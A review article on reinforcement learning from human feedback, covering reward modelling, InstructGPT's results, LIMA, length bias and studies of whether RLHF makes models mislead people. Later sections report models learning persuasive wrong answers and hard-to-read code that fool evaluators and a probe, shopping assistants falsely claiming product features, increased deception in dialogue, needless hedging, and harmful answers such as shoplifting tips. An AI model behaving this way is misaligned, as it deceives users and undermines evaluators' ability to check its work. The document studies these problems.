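# Whether RLHF makes language models clear, relevant and safe, and what it misses in social behaviour

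## How RLHF works and what is claimed for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for doing well. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the system is then trained to score well with that model. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and video games. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, for example, agents in the racing game Enduro learned to keep level with the other cars, although the game awards points for passing them. Researchers later applied the method to language models, first for summarising text and then, in 2022, for following instructions of almost any kind. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of that year, made the method widely known.

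Supporters of RLHF claim that it makes a chatbot's answers clearer, more relevant and safer. In an IBM explainer, *What is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)?*, Bergmann credits it with improving the "relevance, accuracy and ethics" of language models, and says its main advantage is that it can capture nuance and subjectivity. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that RLHF taught its models to be helpful and harmless while improving their results on almost every language test the company ran.

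Bergmann also presents many of the objections to RLHF. The raters who judge the answers disagree about what a good answer is, and a model that learns from a narrow group of them may serve everyone else badly. Stanford HAI's *The Challenge of Aligning AI ChatBots* (2024) adds that changing vocabulary, multilingual users and differing cultural values make language models less accurate. Another complaint is that the models misjudge tone and answer an ambiguous request as though it had only one meaning. These complaints can hold even if RLHF works as claimed, because a method that improves the average answer may still make answers worse for some users or some kinds of request.

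### The three steps

RLHF starts from a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, gives an example of how such a model responds. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, filing deadlines and scraps of web-page data. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and other further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

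The standard recipe for RLHF comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how they used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, whose answers raters found more relevant. The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text that a user gives the model). Imitation teaches the model what an answer looks like. But the model learns one word at a time from a single example answer to each prompt, without learning what would have made that answer better or worse.

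The second step supplies that information. People can usually tell the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one, so the raters now compare. For InstructGPT they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers then trained a reward model on the pairs. This is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links the scores to the raters' choices:

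P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73% of raters will choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split, and if they differ by 2, it predicts that 88% of raters will choose the higher-scoring answer.

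Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the reward model pays a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the average loss is 0.58. The average would rise to 0.69 if both answers had the same score, and to 0.67 if the scores differed by 2. The average loss is therefore lowest when the difference in scores matches the split among the raters.

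In the third step the raters drop out. The language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring answers a little likelier and low-scoring ones a little rarer. InstructGPT went through 256,000 rounds of this on about 31,000 prompts. Training tries to make the following quantity as large as it can:

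E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the current model π writes to it, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. The divergence is the average, over answers that π writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under π divided by its probability under π₀. The number β sets how strongly this movement is penalised, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

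Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02. If each token (a word or piece of a word) in a 200-token answer becomes 1.5 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.02 × 200 × log 1.5, or about 1.6 points. The change is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than that.

The penalty exists because the score is only an estimate of what people want. The reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range. Without the penalty, a language model can drift into text that scores well but reads badly, or in the extreme case into gibberish. Raising the score past the point where real quality stops improving is called over-optimisation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports that reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence. The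 final InstructGPT models were also rewarded for still predicting ordinary text well, because RLHF alone had lowered their results on some public tests of reading and translation.

Direct preference optimisation, a widely used alternative, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves.

### What a comparison records and what it drops

In this recipe, the reward model learns about people only from comparisons. An example in The RLHF Book shows how little information one comparison contains. A user writes in a panic about a presentation the next day. One answer tells the user to practise a few times, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests a single practice run, recommends picking the one or two points that matter most, and gives the user permission to rest. If a rater prefers the second, the training data contain only the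 prompt, the two answers and a label showing which one the rater preferred.

The comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred the second answer. The reason may have been its sympathy, its practical plan, or just its length. A reward model can only separate these using many other comparisons, and it can't separate sympathy from length if the sympathetic answers in the data also tend to be the long ones.

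The record also omits how strongly the rater felt. Anthropic's early raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each mark to a plain win or loss before training the reward model, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook. OpenAI let its InstructGPT raters declare ties and then dropped the ties from the data. How often an answer wins gives some indication of strength, since an answer that nearly everybody prefers ends up with a much higher score than one that wins narrowly. But the score reflects how many raters preferred the answer, not how much it mattered to them. A slight preference shared by every rater therefore produces a wide difference in scores, while an answer that spares one rater in ten serious distress produces only a small difference if the others are indifferent.

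The reward model also receives no information about the rater, only a prompt and an answer. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons went to only one of the 40 or so contractors, so the data seldom show where two of them would have disagreed. A prediction that answer A will be preferred 73% of the time can therefore describe two different situations. Every rater might pick A about three times in four, or 73% of raters might always prefer A while 27% always prefer B. In the second case, an answer that suits the majority fails the same minority every time.

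The training data also mostly leaves out the rest of the conversation. Raters usually judge only the latest reply, and InstructGPT's training treated each prompt and answer as a complete episode. The data doesn't record what happened to the user afterwards, such as whether they slept or gave a decent presentation.

Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives, for example by being clearer, safer or less incorrect. An answer can therefore be chosen even if all the answers shown are wrong.

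### Clarity, relevance and harmlessness

A preference reflects many qualities at once, so evidence that people prefer a model's answers does not show whether those answers are clear, relevant or harmless. Researchers need to measure each of these separately.

An answer is clear if its intended reader understands it. To test this directly, researchers could ask people to answer questions about it or carry out its steps, then count their mistakes. A rater who compares two answers only reports which one seemed easier to follow, and a reader can find a text easy and still misunderstand it. The instructions for the InstructGPT evaluation listed clear language as part of being helpful. However, the form for rating each answer had entries for failing the task, inventing facts and including sexual or violent content, but none for clarity. Any gain in clarity would therefore show up only in the overall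 ratings.

An answer is relevant if it deals with what the user meant to ask and keeps to any limits the user set, such as a length of two paragraphs. InstructGPT's raters answered a yes-or-no question about each of these. But they were reading strangers' prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater's reading could differ from the user's intention. Around 8% of the prompts in their comparison data carried the label "ambiguous". When a prompt has two plausible meanings, a rater will tend to prefer the answer that fits the meaning they saw first, and the reward model will learn to score that answer higher, whichever meaning the user intended.

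A model is harmless if it doesn't produce answers that are harmful according to raters or written rules. To test this, evaluators send the model requests that invite harmful answers and count how many it gives. They also need to test it with innocent requests that look dangerous, since a model that refused everything would pass the first test. Preference can conflict with harmlessness because somebody who asks for something harmful will usually prefer the answer that provides it. The InstructGPT project handled this conflict differently at two stages. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same rater comparing the same two answers could therefore correctly choose one for the training data and the other in the evaluation.

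Harm also depends on what people do with an answer, which raters cannot see. The InstructGPT team at first asked raters whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Raters can answer these from the text alone, but the ratings measure what the text contains rather than any harm it leads to.

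### RLHF in 2026

Developers still use the 2022 recipe, but the RLHF Book describes RLHF as "now just one piece of post-training", the name for everything that happens to a model after it has learned to predict text. Another piece is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code and rewards the model for a correct result. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model compares answers in place of a human rater, usually by following written principles. They also publish specifications of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, after supervised fine-tuning, the company trains its model on a weighted set of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with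 users. Outsiders do not know the weights or, according to Lambert, the balance of human and AI judgements in the latest models. So when a current chatbot flatters its user or refuses a reasonable request, outsiders can seldom tell whether it learned to do so from raters' judgements. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls the link from training data to behaviour "largely unaudited".

### An imperfect art

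RLHF has been described as an "imperfect art", though the author of the phrase is unknown. The description raises the question of what makes the method imperfect and the separate question of which parts of it rest on judgement.

The formula is part of the answer to the first question. A reward model gives each answer a single number, and Lambert traces the justification for this to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. It shows that a single number can represent how much a person values each option, provided the person's preferences meet certain conditions, one of which is that they are never circular. Lambert argues that the preferences in RLHF meet essentially none of these conditions. They drift during rating, they change with how the screen frames the choice, and on complicated questions they can be circular. The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent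 circular preferences. If 73% of raters choose A over B, and 73% choose B over C, the scores in each pair differ by 1. A's score is then 2 higher than C's, so the reward model has to predict that 88% will choose A over C. If most raters actually prefer C to A, no set of scores can fit all three results.

Developers using RLHF have to decide whom to hire as raters, what to tell them, how to word the task, how large to make β and how to weigh one reward signal against another. Anthropic's raters picked the more helpful reply in one set of conversations and the more harmful reply in another, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* warns that this difference caused subtle problems in training. Lambert calls the design of rating screens "more of an art than a science", since few people have studied how small changes to a screen alter what raters choose. Experienced staff at OpenAI also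 spend time talking with a new model after training and before launch, and OpenAI says that their assessment of how it feels to use involves "judgment and taste".

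## InstructGPT: the evidence that answers became more relevant

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for customers who used its language models. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the new models as much better than GPT-3 at following what users intend. In one example, the request was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences". Instead of explaining it, GPT-3 produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT gave an explanation that began "People went to the moon".

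The experiment behind the announcement was the main early evidence that RLHF makes answers more relevant. The models are obsolete by 2026 standards, but few later projects have published as much about their raters, prompts and failures.

### The experiment

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 at three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for ranking, in which contractors ranked the model's answers, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of the prompts for ranking and reinforcement learning came from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Open-ended writing accounted for 46% of the ranking prompts and brainstorming for 11%, while questions about a supplied text made up less than 3%. More than 96% of the data was in English.

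The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Raters scored each model's answer and ranked the answers to the same prompt. Most of the results give the share of prompts on which raters preferred a model's answer to that of a single baseline, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The researchers chose this baseline because its performance was near the middle of the models they compared.

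The researchers also tried to give GPT-3 a fair chance. A base model does better with a few-shot prompt, which starts with a few examples of instructions and good answers. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt, and they used the one that the reward model scored highest.

### What the raters preferred

Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of plain GPT-3 at the same size 85 ± 3% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, so a good prompt closed part of the gap without further training. Raters even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger.

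The test prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for a model that follows instructions. The researchers therefore repeated the test on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

The raters also answered narrower questions about each response. They judged that InstructGPT kept to explicit limits more often, attempted the right task more often, and gave answers more suitable for a customer assistant. These ratings are the study's most direct evidence that relevance improved, but raters gave them on the same screen as the overall score, so a good general impression may have influenced both.

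Raters from the training team agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons, against the 50% expected from random choices without ties. The researchers also hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters agreed with each other on 77.3 ± 1.3% of comparisons and preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first group did. The researchers then trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the raters and tested them on the rest. The models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for raters they had learned from. InstructGPT had evidently learned more than the quirks of individual contractors. But both groups came through the same two agencies, so the results are weak evidence of what other kinds of people would prefer.

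The choice of prompts mattered too. The researchers trained two other copies of GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0, which are public collections of language tasks written as instructions. Each copy was trained on about a million examples. Raters preferred InstructGPT to these copies 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. The public collections lean towards classification and question answering, which a program can grade, but those tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

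### Truth, toxicity and bias

In closed tasks, such as summarising an article, an answer should use only the text supplied. InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

RLHF made InstructGPT follow instructions more closely, so how toxic its outputs were depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT's text was more toxic than GPT-3's, averaging 0.40 against 0.29 on an automatic scorer's scale from 0 to 1.

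In another example, InstructGPT's answer was far more relevant than GPT-3's and, for that reason, more harmful. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 returned a list of other questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee. OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness in training, whereas Anthropic trained its assistant that year to be harmless as well.

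The researchers found no significant improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT on two tests of bias. Each test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measures how evenly the model divides its probability between them. An even split scores 1. GPT-3 scored 0.735 and InstructGPT 0.737 on the pairs about gender and occupation. On the second test, which covers a wider range of social groups, they scored 0.410 and 0.413. When InstructGPT was asked to be respectful, its score on the second test fell to 0.243, which counts as more bias. The researchers were unsure how to interpret this, because the model seemed to become more certain of its choices whether or not they were stereotypes.

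### The alignment tax

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some tasks it had done well. The researchers call this an alignment tax, and they feared that developers would avoid methods with a high tax. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF without the remedy | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
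| SQuAD 2.0 (questions on a passage) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or comparing) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely next event) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

To recover the lost performance, the researchers also trained the model to predict passages from GPT-3's original training data, about eight for every round of reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above its starting point, but the DROP score barely changed. Raters liked the answers as much as before, although training took twice as long. Increasing the KL penalty instead did not work. On the smallest model, the losses remained even at 100 times the usual penalty, and the reward fell sharply.

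RLHF did not cause all of the alignment tax, since training on demonstrations alone lowered the DROP score by 12 points. But with worked examples in the prompt, the demonstrations-only model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so the model still had the skill. The RLHF model trained without pretraining updates mixed in scored only 27.8, also with examples, which suggests that its loss was harder to reverse. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, still lists the remaining losses among the method's main limitations, along with the narrow group of raters.

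### Demonstrations or comparisons?

InstructGPT learned first from demonstrations and then from comparisons, so its lead over GPT-3 could have come from either. Comparing it with a model trained only on demonstrations helps to separate the two effects. InstructGPT beat that model 73.4 ± 2% of the time at the largest size. Raters ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, then the demonstrations-only model, and the RLHF models highest, with a significant gain at each step. RLHF therefore improved the answers noticeably, in the raters' judgment, beyond what imitation had achieved.

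How much RLHF added is harder to say, because the two training stages drew their prompts from different sources. Contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of the demonstration prompts, while customers supplied four in five of the comparison prompts and all of the prompts for reinforcement learning. The test prompts also came from customers, so InstructGPT had more practice on that kind of request than the model trained only on demonstrations. The demonstrations were also short. For the contractors' own prompts, half were 18 tokens or fewer. A model that imitates them will tend to be brief, and raters may have marked it down for that. The study did not train a model on tens of thousands of extra demonstrations, which would have shown how far imitation can go. More examples alone were not enough, since the copies of GPT-3 trained on a million FLAN or T0 examples did worse than the one trained on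 13,000 demonstrations.

The two stages affected truthfulness differently. According to a table in OpenAI's announcement, GPT-3 invented content on 41% of closed tasks, the demonstrations-only model on 8% and InstructGPT on 17% (a little under the paper's figure). RLHF reversed part of the improvement from the demonstrations, perhaps because longer answers leave more room for invention. The pattern was the opposite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-3 gave a true and informative answer 22% of the time, the demonstrations-only model 21% and InstructGPT 41%. The demonstrations accounted for nearly all of the reduction in toxicity when the prompt included a request to be respectful.

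Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power and data that had gone into GPT-3, and OpenAI thought the extra training mostly "unlocks" abilities that the base model already had.

### A thousand good examples

If training only brings out abilities a model already has, a few good examples might be enough. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts with answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and drew the last 50 from a collection of language tasks.

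Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with commercial chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of cases against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities from predicting text, and later training teaches it which style to use with users. On a smaller model, training with up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples brought no improvement, while more varied prompts and better answers did.

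LIMA shows that a model can become a decent assistant without RLHF. It does not show that RLHF adds nothing, because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different base models and the researchers never applied RLHF to LIMA. The 65% also includes ties. LIMA's training data also reflected human preferences. The researchers kept only the top answer to each Stack Exchange question, and only if its score from readers' votes was at least 10, so readers had already done some of the comparing that human raters do in RLHF.

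LIMA was also fragile, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could produce a weak answer. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When one user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and claimed to have used it on dogs before, as a person on a forum might.

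Later studies questioned how superficial this kind of training is. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the LIMA examples and others on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either school mathematics or multi-step questions. The specialised copies did far better on their own tasks. A small dataset can evidently teach more than style, but all the copies were trained by imitation, so the comparison doesn't test RLHF. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) found that models trained by imitation copied patterns from their training examples, which sometimes made answers more detailed but usually made them less accurate. When training adjusted all of a model's parameters, the model also made up more information, using words from the training examples.

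Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that demonstrations matter a lot but do not make preference tuning redundant. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) compared three sets of demonstrations on Llama models, and the best set stayed the best after direct preference optimisation. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that much of the difference between a base model and its chatbot version is in a small set of stylistic words, but argues that reasoning may go deeper than style. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) states that models with only supervised fine-tuning consistently perform worse than those with preference tuning. It bases this on papers from 2022 to 2024, including InstructGPT's, so it adds little independent evidence.

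A plausible reason for the difference is that the two methods use different answers for training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a model learns from experts' answers in supervised fine-tuning and from its own in reinforcement learning. Experts' answers seldom contain the mistakes that a model tends to make, so imitating them gives the model little practice in avoiding those mistakes. The two methods may also affect the model's parameters differently. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning can change a sparse part of the parameters, and that it preserves earlier abilities differently from supervised fine-tuning. On InstructGPT's reading and translation tests, RLHF without the remedy preserved those abilities less well than supervised fine-tuning did.

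### Relevant to whom?

The raters marked the intention as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. For the rest, the study measured how relevant the answer was to what a contractor thought the customer meant. It did not test whether readers understood the answers, for example by reading an explanation of the moon landing to a six-year-old and asking the child what had happened. The study therefore provides no direct evidence for the gain in clarity that people credit to RLHF.

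Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits GPT-3 to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers, and they do not claim to have captured human values in general. Of the nineteen contractors who answered a demographic survey, three-quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. The customers were also an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

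InstructGPT also failed at relevance in ways that the average scores don't show. It did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. When prompted in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote the story in English but sometimes called the frog "the groda". When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories that it attributed to unnamed experts. Under the raters' instructions for the final evaluation, an answer should refute a false premise, but the researchers suspect that too few training prompts contained one for the model to learn this.

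The model hedged when it didn't need to. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed the factors involved, and mentioned only at the end that the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers suspect they caused this by telling raters to reward humility about what one knows, which may have led the raters to favour hedged answers and the reward model to score such answers higher.

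## When raters approve wrong answers: length, confidence and clarity

Most of the evidence that RLHF improved InstructGPT came from raters. But if raters can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one that looks correct, their approval can rise while the answers get no better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They chose tasks with known solutions, showed people answers from models before and after RLHF, and counted how often people misjudged the answers.

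### Judging answers against the clock

In one task, the model answered questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two possible answers and writing an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on example solutions, then applied RLHF. For questions about the passages, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own prompts. For programming, they didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded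 programs for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers about passages. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. The raters didn't know which version of the model had produced each answer, and they earned extra pay for correct judgements.

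| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

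The share of correct answers barely changed. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

The evaluators were no less careful after RLHF. On the passages, they used their full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers ran the same training with true correctness as the reward, the models gave more correct answers, and people approved the remaining wrong ones much less often than after ordinary RLHF. The problem therefore seems to have come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

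### How the answers became more convincing

Before RLHF, the flaws in the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot. One argument started in favour of the first option and ended in favour of the second. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence looked better. One question was what would happen if funds moved to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model wrongly answered, both before and after RLHF, that publishers would have more money. Before RLHF it gave only general reasoning, but afterwards it added made-up quotations full of statistics, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the UK economy. The statistics were about national economies and didn't show that publishers would gain, but an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

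The programs became more convincing in a different way, because they were harder to read. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. On one problem, the earlier program passed 58.1% of the dataset's tests, and an evaluator found its mistake just by reading it. The later program passed only 32.6%. The evaluator struggled to follow it, wrote three tests instead, and accepted it when it passed all three.

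Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could catch such errors automatically. Probes had been almost perfect at spotting faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them on cue. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing.

### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented their results as the product of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, and the reward models received no passage at all. In a check that Chandna and colleagues ran, GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as no longer containing enough information to answer the question.

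The model could therefore seldom work out the correct answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, so the model could only learn to argue well. Accuracy in the Chatbot Arena setting was about 52% before RLHF and 50% after, no better than guessing between two options. The evaluators had the whole passage and could have checked the answers, but training didn't use their judgements.

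Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment but gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and asked the model to reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from letting the models read the full passage. The researchers did not show the new answers to people, however, so nobody knows whether the 28% that were still wrong had become more convincing.

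The critics did not retrain the programming model. Its training software had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

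In a reply included in the forum version, the original team says it withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check a long source either. The team adds that training software commonly cuts long texts. The first point is reasonable, since many raters do judge answers without checking them, but a rater's haste doesn't justify keeping the passage from the model itself. The experiment shows that RLHF can produce persuasive mistakes when the reward can't separate right from wrong, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary projects. The programming result holds up best against the criticism, although it depends on only ten evaluators and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

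### Wrong answers from a model that has the facts

A model can also learn to mislead when it does have the information. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested shopping assistants built on Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The user wanted a particular feature, such as 5G, and the assistant's instructions either stated whether the cheapest product had it or left this unspecified.

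When the product lacked the feature, the Llama 3 assistant claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the information was missing, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had mainly weakened the link between these estimates and what the assistant told the user, and had left the estimates largely intact.

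The assistant made false claims even about products it had been told lacked the feature, so missing information can't explain those claims. But the training was also unusual in rewarding customers' satisfaction during the conversation, before they could discover that a cheap phone lacked a feature they had been promised. The exact percentages also depend on the accuracy of the language model that classified the assistants' claims.

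Training can make models more or less deceptive, depending on the situation. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compares base models with their chat versions in several kinds of conversation. In a cooperative task about nutrition, the chat versions were up to 70% less deceptive. In a conversation about housing, where deception could help the model reach its goal, the smaller Llama 3.1 chat model was 32% more deceptive than its base model, and the larger one was 235% more deceptive. Chat models go through several kinds of training, so RLHF may not fully explain either change.

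### Longer answers

Raters also respond to features that are easier to see than accuracy, most obviously length. A longer answer may contain more useful information, or it may only look more thorough. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from length alone.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and RLCD contains conversations with artificially generated preferences. RLHF made the answers longer in all three cases. On WebGPT, the average rose from 100 tokens to 230.

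To separate length from other qualities, the researchers grouped the answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. Improvements unrelated to length should have raised the reward there too. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups. Improvements at the same length therefore made up 2% of the gain, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is less reliable because the answers before and after training overlapped little in length. With a KL penalty three times as large, the lengths overlapped more and the figure rose to 15%.

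The researchers then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, automated judges preferred these answers to the supervised fine-tuned model's 56% of the time, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may have favoured long answers, although generating eight answers and choosing the longest won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT, and those answers were longer on average than the ones from length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty helped by discouraging the model from moving too far from its starting point, as it would have done by padding answers with repetition. Training for length may instead have pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

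Several remedies reduced length, but none worked on every dataset. Rescaling the rewards during training cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and judges liked the shorter answers almost as much (49% to 51%). On RLCD, answers from a model trained this way lost 59% of comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF. Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage removed the reward model's preference for length, but its accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. The original reward model had evidently learned little about those answers besides their length.

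Length can also distort leaderboards that rank chatbots by users' votes. One correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ · ΔL)

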